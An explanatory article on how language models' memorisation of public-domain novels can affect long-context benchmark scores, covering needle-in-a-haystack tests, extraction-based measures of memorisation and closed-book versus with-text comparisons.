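# Memorised books in long-context tests, and shuffled snippets as a control

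## Long-context tests and why old books fill them

A long-context test measures how well a language model uses a long input. The tester gives the model a text as long as a report, a novel or several novels, and asks a question that only one part of the text can answer. Many of these tests use old novels. The model was probably trained on the same novels, so it may answer from memory instead of using the input. Some test makers therefore cut the novels into short passages and join them in random order.

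Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, equates 4,096 tokens with about 3,000 words of text. The context is everything a user gives a model in one request, including the instructions and the question, and the context window is the largest context the model accepts. Context windows have grown fast. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, accepted 4,096 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000, roughly the length of a novel. Several models now accept a million, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

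A model also has what it learned in pretraining, when developers run an enormous body of text through it and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gets better at predicting each next token. According to *Motif 3* (2026), that model's developers used about 12.5 trillion tokens and collected the last of them in March 2026. That date is Motif 3's training cutoff, so its training data contains nothing written later. A test maker who uses this week's news can rely on the cutoff to keep the text unfamiliar, but one who uses a novel from 1840 cannot, because the novel predates every model's cutoff.

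Memorisation is the storage of specific training text in a model's weights, so that the model can reproduce or recognise it. When a model correctly answers a question about a familiar text, the answer may have come from the context or from the weights, and the tester cannot tell which from the score alone.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

*Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) credits the best-known long-context test to Greg Kamradt. He improvised it to see whether models could use their large new context windows, and ran it on GPT-4 when OpenAI raised that model's window to 128,000 tokens. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text, the haystack, and asks the model about that sentence. Filler is haystack text that is irrelevant to the question and only makes the input longer.

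Machlab and Battle (2024) print a complete prompt of this kind in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*. The opening instruction describes the model as an assistant that "answers a question using only the provided information". Essays by the investor Paul Graham follow. The needle, "PistachioAI received a patent before its Series A" (an early round of investment in a start-up), appears in the middle of a passage about working on one's own projects. The prompt ends with the question "What did PistachioAI receive before its Series A?", and the model passes if it answers that the company received a patent.

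Testers learn little from one such prompt, so they vary the length of the haystack and the depth of the needle. Machlab and Battle ran most of their nine models at 35 lengths and 35 depths, or 1,225 prompts for each needle. GPT-4 Turbo graded every reply from 1 to 5, and a model's score was the share of available points it earned. The results showed that a model may not reliably retrieve facts from all the text its context window can hold. Mistral 7B v0.1 accepts 32,768 tokens, but it scored between 41% and 44% on the three needles, and its results worsened sharply in haystacks longer than about a thousand tokens.

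In another needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. GPT-4 Turbo often ignored this and recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and other sights that it had presumably learned about in training. It scored 68.2%, but 93.7% when the same sentence was rewritten around two invented places, "Thornfield Hollow" and "Harmony Glen Nature Preserve". Only four of the nine models did worse on San Francisco than on Thornfield Hollow, and the other five did slightly better. GPT-4 Turbo also scored 100% on PistachioAI, so some of the variation between needles must come from wording and not from memory. Still, when GPT-4 Turbo recommended other San Francisco sights, it was plainly answering from its weights after being told to use only the text.

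In that example the model's knowledge concerned the subject of the needle. Old books raise the matter of the haystack itself.

### Why test makers choose old books

A haystack for a million-token window is about 730,000 words long. Test makers can build one from novels, which are already long and written in natural prose. They could instead repeat a few stock sentences, but people seldom give models text like that. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili chose narrative fiction because its tangled character relations and sustained storytelling make a fact harder to find than in repetitive synthetic text.

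Old novels also have a legal advantage. A book enters the public domain when its copyright expires, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) says that in the United States, as of 2024, this applied to books published before 1929. Anyone may copy and republish such a book, so a test maker can release the haystacks along with the questions and let others rerun the test. Releasing copyrighted text is risky, and Kandpal and colleagues mention that copyright complaints have forced the removal of training datasets such as the Pile, a large public collection.

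The usual source of old books is Project Gutenberg, an online library of more than 75,000 digitised works, most of them in the public domain. *Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (2026), a paper on a different subject, describes the library's appeal as "large, clean corpora without licensing friction".

### The same books in training data

Developers want these books for much the same reasons. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) call books "an essential source" of long and complex text and add that the overwhelming majority are still under copyright. Long text that is free to use is therefore scarce, so the people who train models and the people who test them end up using the same books. The training material Baack and colleagues describe includes PG19, a set of Gutenberg books that other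 researchers had assembled to benchmark language models.

The Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues built entirely from public-domain and openly licensed text, contains 55,454 documents from Project Gutenberg after filtering. These supply 5 billion, or 0.5%, of the roughly one trillion tokens on which the team trained its model Comma v0.1-1T. Two more collections, one of books published before 1929 and one from the Library of Congress, bring the share of old books to nearly 2%. Kandpal and colleagues also name the Pile, Dolma and RedPajama as training collections that contain books.

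A popular novel may well appear in more than one of these collections. The team removed duplicates, but it treated two documents as copies only if they shared more than 90% of their runs of twenty consecutive words or tokens. One misread word in a scanned book changes twenty of these runs. A scan with more than about one scattered error in every 200 words would therefore not count as a copy of the clean Gutenberg edition. The model would train on both, and this repetition makes memorisation more likely.

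*Apertus* describes how the Swiss model's developers deliberately planted Gutenberg passages in the training data, each repeated a set number of times from 1 to 128, to study how much the model would later recite. Another collection of public-domain books, all published after 1900, supplied about a tenth of the text used to extend the model's context window from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens, so old books also helped teach the skill that long-context tests measure.

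Leaving Project Gutenberg out of the training data would not guarantee that a model had never seen the books, since copies circulate on the web. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) set out to control exactly how often a model saw each Gutenberg excerpt, and first had to filter the library so that "prior web familiarity" would not explain what the model could later reproduce.

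All of this evidence comes from models whose developers describe their data. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili note that the makers of the commercial systems they tested mostly do not disclose their training data. There is strong reason to presume that this data includes the books, but only tests on the models themselves can confirm it. A model may also have trained on a book without memorising it. The one-trillion-token Comma mixture, for example, contains the Gutenberg collection just once, and a model may be able to recite little of a novel after a single pass.

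### Filler, or the subject of the questions

A test can use a book in two quite different ways, and memory works differently in each.

In the first, the book is filler. Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack*, built a benchmark of this kind called BABILong. They started from bAbI, an older set of reasoning exercises in which simulated characters move about and handle objects. A program generates facts such as "Mary travelled to the office" and then a question such as "Where is Mary?" Harder exercises need two or three facts. For example, if Mary picked up the milk and then went to the hallway, the milk is in the hallway. They scattered the facts among sentences from PG19 books, which they kept in their natural order, and added more of the books until the text reached the length they wanted, up to millions of tokens. They picked PG19 for the length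 of its books and for their "naturally occurring long contexts".

The BABILong paper also argues that a generated benchmark avoids contamination, the presence of a test's texts, questions or answers in training data. This is right for the questions and answers, which depend on generated facts, such as where Mary went, that a model could not have learned from a novel. But the filler is intact text, meaning books in their original order, and a model may have seen every sentence of it in training except the inserted ones.

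The Balzac study by Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also uses books as filler. Its haystack comes from 38 novels of *La Comédie humaine*, Honoré de Balzac's cycle of loosely connected stories set in nineteenth-century France. The novels, taken from Project Gutenberg, total about two million tokens, twice the largest context window in the study. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili inserted facts that suit the story, which blend in better than the patent Machlab and Battle put into an essay, and then gave the model a 30-question quiz.

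To make haystacks of a given length, the pair summarised Balzac's novels piece by piece, so that 100,000 tokens might shrink to 80,000. Word-for-word memory is probably less useful with such a text, but knowledge of the characters and plots would still apply. They evidently had memory in mind, because they set a small sampling penalty meant to discourage generic answers from the models' weights, but they kept the story in order.

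In the second use, the questions are about the book itself. NovelQA, a benchmark from 2024, gives a model a whole novel and asks about details in it. If the novel is *Pride and Prejudice* and the question is whom Elizabeth Bennet marries, a model can answer from memory, without using the supplied text.

When a book is only filler, the model cannot answer from memory, because the test maker invented the needle, the inserted sentence it has to find. Knowing the book could therefore affect the score only indirectly. The needle might stand out more against prose the model can predict, which would raise the score, or the remembered story might distract the model from the needle, which would lower it. The model's knowledge of the book is not enough to show that either effect occurs.

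### The four premises behind shuffled snippets

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, a needle test that uses books as filler, took the precaution of building their haystacks from short passages. The technique is snippet concatenation: the test maker cuts short continuous passages, or snippets, from several books and joins them at random. The stated reason is brief, namely that the books are publicly available and models may have memorised them. Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

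1. Models have memorised the books.
2. This memory distorts the score, so that a model does better or worse than it would on unfamiliar text of the same kind.
3. Cutting the books into snippets and shuffling them removes the memory, or enough of it to stop the distortion.
4. Cutting and shuffling change nothing else that matters to the score.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A model might have memorised a novel but find an invented needle in it just as easily as in an unfamiliar one, in which case shuffling would be harmless but pointless. Or the model might still recall the text after it is cut into snippets. NoLiMa's snippets are under 250 tokens, or up to about 180 words, which is long enough to contain some famous opening paragraphs in full.

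The second premise, that memory does harm, is most plausible when the questions are about the book itself. Shuffling snippets is of little use there, because a question about how a marriage came about, for example, depends on the order of events. Shuffled snippets are better suited to filler, whose order does not affect the right answer, but it is harder to show that memory of filler does any harm.

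The fourth premise is hard to reconcile with the reasons for choosing books. Kuratov and colleagues wanted long text that occurs naturally, and Ebrahimzadeh and Salili wanted sustained narrative. A haystack of shuffled snippets has natural sentences and paragraphs, but every couple of hundred words it jumps to another scene and often to another book. If those jumps make a needle easier or harder to find, the gap between the shuffled and intact scores reflects more than memory.

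## How much of a book a model memorises, and how this is measured

Of the four premises behind shuffled snippets, the first, that models have memorised the books, is the easiest to test. Researchers can try to make a model recite them, and they call a successful attempt extraction. A model that repeats a long passage of its training data word for word has almost certainly memorised it, but a model that fails to do so may still have stored something that the prompt did not elicit. Extraction tests therefore give a minimum for how much a model has memorised.

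### From a yes or no to a probability

The standard test is discoverable extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens of a text from the training data, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and lets it write the next 50. The attempt succeeds only if those 50 tokens, about 37 words, match the original exactly.

Discoverable extraction can miss passages that a model has memorised well. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the test uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable one. If the correct token is even slightly less probable than another at any of the 50 steps, the whole passage counts as a failure. In everyday use, software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the model may still produce a passage that failed under greedy decoding.

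Probabilistic extraction measures how likely the model is to produce the exact continuation. If the passage z consists of tokens x₁ to x₁₀₀, that probability is

p_z = P(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉)

Each factor is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given all the correct tokens before it. The tester runs the passage through the model once, reads off the 50 probabilities and multiplies them, without generating any text. In the usual version, the model can choose only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, so p_z is zero if the correct token is ever outside those 40.

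A product of 50 such probabilities is small even when each one is large. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p_z is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Over 100 tokens, it would be about 0.003%. A p_z of 0.5% over 50 tokens therefore means that the model gave the correct tokens high probabilities on average.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted when p_z, the probability that the model recites the 50-token continuation exactly, is at least 0.1%, or about once in a thousand attempts. At that threshold, the correct tokens have an average probability (a geometric mean) of 87%. If three of the 50 tokens had a probability of only 10%, the other 47 would each need a probability of 100%.

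Famous lines can score far higher. One sentence in *The Great Gatsby* calls Tom and Daisy Buchanan careless people who smash things up and leave others to clean up the mess. Given the first part of that sentence, Llama 1 30B, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters, has a 35.2% chance of producing the remaining 32 tokens exactly, so it would take fewer than three attempts on average to get the full quotation.

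To check whether a fluent model could reach 0.1% on unseen text just by guessing well, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on novels published in 2025, after the training cutoff of the Llama 3.1 models. In one of these, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold. A model is therefore very unlikely to reach the threshold on text it hasn't memorised.

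### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues applied this measure to whole books. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 titles from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They drew 100 of the titles at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure academic works, some public-domain classics and books by authors who were suing Meta.

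For each book, the researchers tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone. They overlapped the passages because nobody outside the companies knows how the developers divided the books during training, and a model may recite a sentence from one starting point but not from another a few words away. The result for each book is its coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

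Most models had memorised very little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 titles, and often the group could extract only the copyright notice. The group also drew passages at random from across Books3 and could extract only about 0.6% of them from this model.

Coverage of individual books varied widely around that average. In the same model, it was 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Given only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and the chapter headings, Llama 3.1 70B wrote out a nearly exact copy of the entire Harry Potter novel.

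The table shows coverage for six public-domain titles in seven of the models.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 2 27B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Liberty* | 2.4% | 23.1% | 73.1% | 90.8% | 80.5% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 1.5% | 12.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 26.9% | 33.6% | 8.7% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.9% | 56.9% | 72.6% | 84.2% | 27.3% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
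| *Frankenstein* | 0.6% | 11.9% | 65.2% | 83.5% | 35.3% | 49.2% | 21.9% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 76.1% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 1.7% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 24.9% | 8.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B has clearly memorised these six books, so a test that used *Pride and Prejudice* as filler would give it a text it could mostly recite. Pythia 12B has not memorised any of them. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia on a collection that included Books3, so the model's low scores are not simply due to its never having seen the books.

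Size explains part of the difference, since larger models generally memorise more. But Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B is slightly larger than Llama 3.1 70B, and its coverage of *Ulysses* was below 1%, though it had still memorised four-fifths of *On Liberty*. Models from the same company also differ. Coverage of *Ulysses* rose from 1.6% in Llama 1 65B to 10% in Llama 2 70B and 66% in Llama 3 70B. Even between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are closely related and the same size, coverage of *Pride and Prejudice* was 30% in one and 57% in the other.

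Phi 4 is a useful comparison because Microsoft trained it mainly on synthetic text and left out whole copyrighted books. Its training data may still include public-domain works, and its coverage of *Frankenstein* was 22%. Leaving out pirated books evidently does not exclude the public-domain books that test makers prefer.

Coverage is a share of the whole file, and the files come from modern editions, which may contain introductions and notes that the model never memorised. The file of *1984*, for example, contains such a foreword and appendix, and its coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was 81% even though almost all of the novel itself was extractable. The figures for the older classics may be too low for the same reason.

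All six titles are famous, and Cooper and colleagues deliberately included several of them. Most works on Project Gutenberg have few readers, so six classics are weak evidence of how much of those works a model memorises. Free availability is not enough to make a model memorise a book. Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* appeared in 2003 under a licence that lets anyone copy it, but its coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was 1.1%.

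### Memory that exact recitation misses

The same coverage figures leave out text that a model can reproduce almost word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this omission in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* by accepting continuations that differed from the original by up to five tokens.

One example is a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, tested on Llama 1 13B. The model's greedy continuation, which had a probability of 14.8%, differed slightly from the book, so the passage would count as a failure under discoverable extraction. The exact text had a probability of 14.3%, well above the 0.1% threshold, so it counts as a success under probabilistic extraction. Adding up the versions with small differences gave a probability of at least 71.6%, so on most attempts the model would produce the passage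 with at most a few tokens changed.

Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B had 4,324 extractable passages from the novel when they allowed some differences from the book's text. Exact matching would have missed 1,606 of these, more than a third. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space beside a dash, a spelling or a comma. The group suggests that the model may have trained on several editions of the book, which is likely for public-domain novels because training collections contain duplicate copies.

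Measured coverage also depends on the length of the prefix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Cooper and colleagues measured coverage of about 12.5% in Llama 3.1 70B with a 50-token prefix from the book, and nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix. The longer prompt still didn't contain the next sentence, but it helped the model reproduce text it had memorised. Some other passages could not be extracted however long the prefix was, and coverage of the unseen 2025 novel stayed at zero apart from its copyright notice.

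A haystack of intact text gives a model thousands of tokens of the book before any sentence, far more than the 50 in the standard test. The coverage figures in the table may therefore understate how familiar the same books are to a model that reads them whole. A short snippet provides much less of this context. The position of a passage within the prompt also matters.

A model can also memorise text too weakly for it to be extracted in any realistic number of attempts. To detect this, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to text from its training data with those it assigns to similar text from after the training cutoff. The model cannot have memorised the newer text, so its probabilities there show how well it can guess. Clearly higher probabilities on the older text are evidence of memorisation.

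They first showed why the comparison is necessary. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the opening of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. When it had to produce ten tokens, it exactly matched 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been ordinary guessing, so completing a short phrase from a novel does not show that a model memorised the novel. With 50 tokens, the rate on newer passages was close to zero, and the one match came from text that had been in the training data after all.

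For books, the group paired each title with a later one by the same author. Llama 3.1's training data included Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* but not *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the same series. The group removed the new novel's quotations from older works, including Poe's "The Raven", and recorded the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining passage. It counted a passage of *The Hunger Games* as memorised only if its probability was higher than that.

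For the four pairs of books in the study, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, far below 0.1%. The memorised share of *The Da Vinci Code* rose from 10% at the old threshold to 68.5% at the new one, and that of *The Hunger Games* rose from 14% to 53.3%. The new thresholds did not make every book look memorised, since only one passage in *Killer Instinct* exceeded its threshold.

Most of this additional text would never appear in a model's output. Cooper and colleagues calculate that extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. They therefore propose calling text extractable only if it is both memorised and obtainable within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed.

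The larger figure could matter more to a test maker, though the smaller one may be what matters to a copyright lawyer. In a long-context test, the model does not have to recite the book, because the tester supplies it. Memorisation can affect the result just by making the text more predictable than unfamiliar prose, and the low thresholds detect this.

The same-author comparison requires new work by the author, so it can't be done for long-dead writers such as Arthur Conan Doyle, Austen and Balzac. Researchers can use recent prose by other writers instead, but the match is looser, because a model might find nineteenth-century prose easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memory. For old books, the coverage figures at 0.1% are therefore safe as minimums, but the full extent of memorisation is harder to establish.

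All of these methods measure how much of a book's wording a model remembers. A model that has low coverage of a book and can't recite a page of it may still recognise the book or know who marries whom in it.

### What makes a model memorise a passage

Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *The Great Gatsby* but not *Sandman Slim*. They could not isolate the cause, because they did not control how often each text appeared in training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a set of models for isolating such causes and released them in *Hubble*.

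The researchers inserted short passages from Project Gutenberg books into a large collection of filtered web text, along with Wikipedia passages, invented biographies, test questions and other material. They randomly assigned each Gutenberg passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before training, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted material, so that copies already in the web text would not add to the counts. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference between passages that appeared once and passages that appeared 64 times must come from the repetition, not the writing.

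The main experiment used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For every combination, Wei and colleagues also trained a standard model without the insertions. The inserted material made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, so it had little effect on the models' general ability.

Memorisation increased with the number of copies of a passage, and the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every measure than those trained on 100 billion. Memorisation therefore depends on how common a passage is relative to the rest of the training data. Sixteen copies make up about the same share of the larger training set as three do of the smaller one.

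Timing had an equally clear effect. Wei and colleagues trained additional 1-billion-parameter models in which the passages appeared during only one part of training. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter, the model forgot them during the rest of training and had not memorised them by the end. When they all appeared in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread throughout. Two models trained on the same Gutenberg collection could therefore memorise quite different amounts of it, depending on when the books appeared.

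Wei and colleagues divided the Gutenberg books into popular and unpopular ones by download count. They expected models to memorise the popular ones better, since web pages are more likely to discuss them. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference and the 8-billion-parameter models only a slight one, which is harder to reconcile with the famous titles in the table.

This is probably because the experiment held the number of copies equal. Outside the experiment, a popular novel has more editions, scans and quotations on the web, so a model sees its sentences more often. Fame probably matters mostly because it brings repetition. If so, a test maker cannot keep memorised text out of a haystack just by choosing books with few downloads, because an obscure book that appears many times in the training data may be as well memorised as a classic.

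Whether a model counts as having memorised a passage also depends on the measure. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave measurably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data than a model that had not seen them. A test of exact reproduction found no difference at four copies and first showed one at 16.

The *Hubble* models are small by commercial standards, and their inserted texts are passages, not whole novels, so the numbers of copies do not carry over directly to other models. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest *Hubble* training set and far more than Llama 1. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3 memorised more of the books than Llama 1 did, although dilution alone would have had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that Meta also trained on books from LibGen, another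 pirate library, which would have added copies of many titles, but Meta has not published enough detail to confirm or rule this out.

### What a test maker can assume about a particular book

The measurements cover only some of the models in use, because calculating p_z requires the probability of every token, which researchers can get from open-weight models but generally not from commercial ones. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still recovered long stretches of some books from commercial systems, including nearly all of two public-domain works, though most of their attempts yielded far less.

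The other 2026 studies also examined older models, such as Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, but their results suggest what to look for in newer ones. More parameters and more copies of a book increase memorisation, while a larger training set and the removal of duplicates reduce it. A model's release date or size is not enough to work out how much of a novel it has memorised without knowing all of these factors.

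A test maker therefore cannot conclude that a model memorised a book just because the book was in its training data. It is safe to assume that a large Llama model has memorised *Pride and Prejudice* or *The Great Gatsby*, but it probably cannot recite a little-read novel that appeared once early in training. Many haystacks fall between these cases. None of the 200 books is by Balzac, for example, so testing them does not directly measure how well any model knows the novels that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili used. The same haystack can also be familiar to one model and new to another, which matters whenever a benchmark ranks the two.

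## How knowing a book can change a test score

The second premise behind shuffled snippets is that memorising a book can change a model's score. If it didn't, memorisation wouldn't matter to a test maker. When the questions are about the book, a tester can check this by asking them without supplying the text. The share the model answers correctly is its closed-book score. When the book is only filler, this check doesn't help, and any effect of memory is much harder to detect.

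### Asking about a novel without supplying it

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, 65 in the public domain and 24 under copyright. Most of the question writers were students of English literature, and they wrote about novels they had already read. One question is how Jean Valjean is related to Ultime Fauchelevent in *Les Misérables* (they are the same man). Another is how many candles Madame Magloire lit for the bishop's last dinner with Valjean. Plot summaries reveal Valjean's alias, but little besides the novel itself mentions the candles.

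Every question has an open format, in which the model writes a short answer that GPT-4 grades, and a multiple-choice format, in which the model picks one of four options. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the questions in both formats, first with the novels and then without them.

| Model | Multiple choice, no text | Multiple choice, with text | Open answers, no text | Open answers, with text |
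|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.94% | 71.80% | 34.30% | 46.88% |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.77% | 66.84% | 22.36% | 46.04% |

Newer models replaced GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 long ago, but these figures show how little scores on a test about famous novels can depend on having the text. GPT-4 earned 85% of its multiple-choice score and 73% of its open-answer score without seeing any of the text. Claude 2.1 earned just under half of its open-answer score without the text.

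The benchmark's makers tried to avoid this. Before writing their question templates, they tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to find what information about novels the models lacked. They then wrote many templates about small details and about events spread over several chapters.

A model can get a high closed-book score without being able to recite the book, because it also learns from films, reviews and fan fiction that retell famous stories. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models overlooked minor details because these retellings leave them out, which makes them rarer in the training data. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a study of question answering about literature, a model without the text answered 44.1% of the questions correctly, yet none of its answers reproduced the source's wording exactly. The 44.1% is approximate because the grading model returned no verdict on 45 answers.

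The scores with the text also depend on more than reading. The NovelQA books average more than 200,000 tokens, but GPT-4 accepted only 128,000, so Wang and colleagues cut the ends off the longer novels to make them fit. They still asked GPT-4 about the missing chapters, and any correct answers must have come from memory, guessing or inference from earlier chapters.

In a further test, the models had to quote the passages that supported their answers. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 for the correctness of these passages and Claude 2.1 scored 24, well below their scores for the answers. A model that answered from memory would produce this pattern, but so would one that no longer followed the instruction to quote after reading 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues prefer the second explanation because many replies scored zero.

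### Allowing for guesses

A model that knows nothing about a book still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Suppose that it knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score p is then

p = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

and solving for k gives

k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

For GPT-4's closed-book score on NovelQA, k = (0.609 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.48. For Claude 2.1, it is about 0.36. By this estimate, GPT-4 could answer nearly half of the questions without guessing and without being given the novels.

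That is probably too high, because GPT-4 correctly answered only 34.3% of the same questions without options. If it had known exactly those answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it would have scored about 51% on multiple choice, ten points less than it did. To reach 61%, it must have been right on about 41% of the questions it could not answer without options. A guess among four options is right a third of the time after ruling out one, and half the time after ruling out two.

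GPT-4 may have ruled out options because it partly remembered the novel, or because some of them looked implausible even to someone who hadn't read it. GPT-4 drafted the wrong options, and the team then checked them by hand. The open-answer score may instead understate what a model knows, since a model may recognise an answer that it cannot produce unaided. The share of answers that GPT-4 knew is therefore roughly 34% to 48%, depending on how much partial knowledge counts as knowing.

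### Newer tests

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) compiled 503 four-option questions about novels, financial reports, computer code and other long documents for *LongBench v2*. They tested five models with and without the documents. Without them, the models scored between 25.8% and 33.1%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. After the correction for guessing, GPT-4o, the best of the five, could answer about 11% of the questions without guessing, and the weakest could answer about 1%.

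Scores varied by type of question. On the 175 questions about a single document, 72 of which use novels, GPT-4o scored 40.0% without the text and 48.6% with it. Four of the five models scored between 34% and 38% on questions about code without being given the code. Bai and colleagues think the models may have been trained on some of these novels and code repositories.

The smaller groups of questions need more caution. On 39 questions about long dialogues, GPT-4o scored 38.5% without the text and GLM-4-Plus scored 10.3%, a difference of eleven questions. On 33 questions about tables and other structured data, two models got only two right, well below chance, probably because they declined to pick an option when they had nothing to read. The correction for guessing assumes that the model always guesses, so here it gives a meaningless negative share of known answers.

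Bai and colleagues had also sent back any question that three smaller models all answered correctly when given the text. This would have removed some questions that models could answer from memory, so the low closed-book scores partly result from how the team chose the questions.

For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 103 novels in English and Chinese and had the model DeepSeek-R1 write questions from encyclopedia summaries and matching passages of the books. They then gave four strong models each question and the novel's title, but not its text, and deleted every question that any of the four answered correctly. This filter accounts for most of the reduction from 11,584 questions to 1,124, so thousands of the questions were evidently answerable by at least one model that had not been shown the book.

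On the remaining questions, closed-book scores ranged from 3.8% for GPT-4.1 mini to 11.7% for OpenAI's o1. The filter was designed to keep these scores low, so they do not show that newer models have less knowledge of novels than GPT-4 had in 2024. The filter was also imperfect. All four models used for filtering had failed every remaining question once, but on a second run they answered between 4.0% and 10.4% correctly. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model cannot answer a question.

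Models can infer some closed-book answers from general knowledge. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark not specifically about novels, reports an average accuracy across 12 models of 0.31 without the documents and 0.73 with them. The questions models could still answer without the documents were largely ones that common sense or general knowledge of policy could settle. When asked how many obstacles a document described, a model without the text answered "many", but the document named two. A closed-book score is therefore an upper estimate of what a model remembers about the text.

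NovelQA remains in use. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains models to read books in small portions, describes over 30% of the NovelQA books as not publicly released and therefore unlikely to have been memorised. But the benchmark's makers left those novels out of the public release because of copyright, and bookshops still sell them. Other copies may well have reached the training data, as copies of the first Harry Potter novel did.

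### Separating memory from reading

When a model is given the text, its score reflects both what it remembered and what it read. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models under Matched Evidence Conditions* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy with a supplied text cannot show which of the two produced a correct answer. Comparing that score with the closed-book score, which is measured without the text, can roughly separate them.

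Let m be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the text, and let r be the share of the remaining questions that it gets right by reading. The score s is then

s = m + (1 − m)r

and the reading rate is

r = (s − m) / (1 − m)

For GPT-4's open answers on NovelQA, r = (0.469 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343), or about 19%. For Claude 2.1, r is about 30%. The two models scored almost the same when given the text, 46.88% and 46.04%, but Claude 2.1 seems to have got considerably more of its score from reading the text.

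On multiple choice, GPT-4 scored five points higher than Claude 2.1 but had a lower reading rate, 28% against 31%. Correcting both scores for guessing would not change these rates, because the correction divides the numerator and the denominator by the same 0.75. Part of GPT-4's disadvantage came from its shorter context window, since it could not read the chapters that the testers had cut. Ranking the two by their multiple-choice scores would still have put the model with more prior knowledge ahead of the one that gained more from the text.

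Memory adds m(1 − r) to the score, which is the difference between s and r. For GPT-4's open answers, that is about 28 of the 47 points. The model in *NS-ST-GraphRAG* had a higher closed-book score, 44.1%, but it scored 91.5% with the text. These scores imply a reading rate of roughly 85%, so memory added only about 7 points. On SagaScale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.4% without the novels and 79.6% with them, so memory added about 2 points.

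Memory inflates the score most when a model reads badly. The inflation shrinks as reading improves, even if the model has memorised the books just as well. Memory can still make two models that read well look more alike than they are. If both can answer half the questions from memory, and they answer 80% and 90% of the rest by reading, they will score 90% and 95%, so a 10-point difference in reading becomes a 5-point difference in score.

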